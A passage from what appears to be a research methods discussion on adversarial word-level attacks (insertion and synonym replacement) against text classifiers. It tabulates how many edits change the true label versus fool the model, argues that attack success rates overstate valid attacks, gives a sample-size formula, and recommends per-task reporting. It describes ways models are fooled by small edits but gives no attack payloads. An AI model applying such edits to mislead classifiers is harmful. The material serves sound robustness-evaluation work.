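| Edits that change the correct label | 100 | 20 |
| Correct changes of prediction | 90 | 18 |
| Harmless edits that fool the model | 45 | 49 |
| Apparent successes | 135 | 67 |
| Share of successes that are invalid | 67% | 27% |

In this example, insertion appears twice as successful as synonym replacement but produces slightly fewer valid adversarial examples. Even a fairly small risk that each edit makes the example invalid leads to a large share of false successes. Reporting the number of valid examples alongside the attack success rate would reveal these false successes.

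The experiment would also need more texts than the BAE study used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two validity rates p and q at the usual 5% significance level, each kind of edit needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

texts, with one judgement per text. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% would take about 900 texts for each kind of edit. With only 100, the difference would have to be about 16 percentage points. Using several judges per text and editing the same originals in each way would reduce the number needed.

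Finally, the researchers should repeat the test on short reviews, news topics and inference pairs, and report the results for each separately. For inference pairs, they should also report edits to the premise and the hypothesis separately, since the same edit can change the correct label in one but not in the other.
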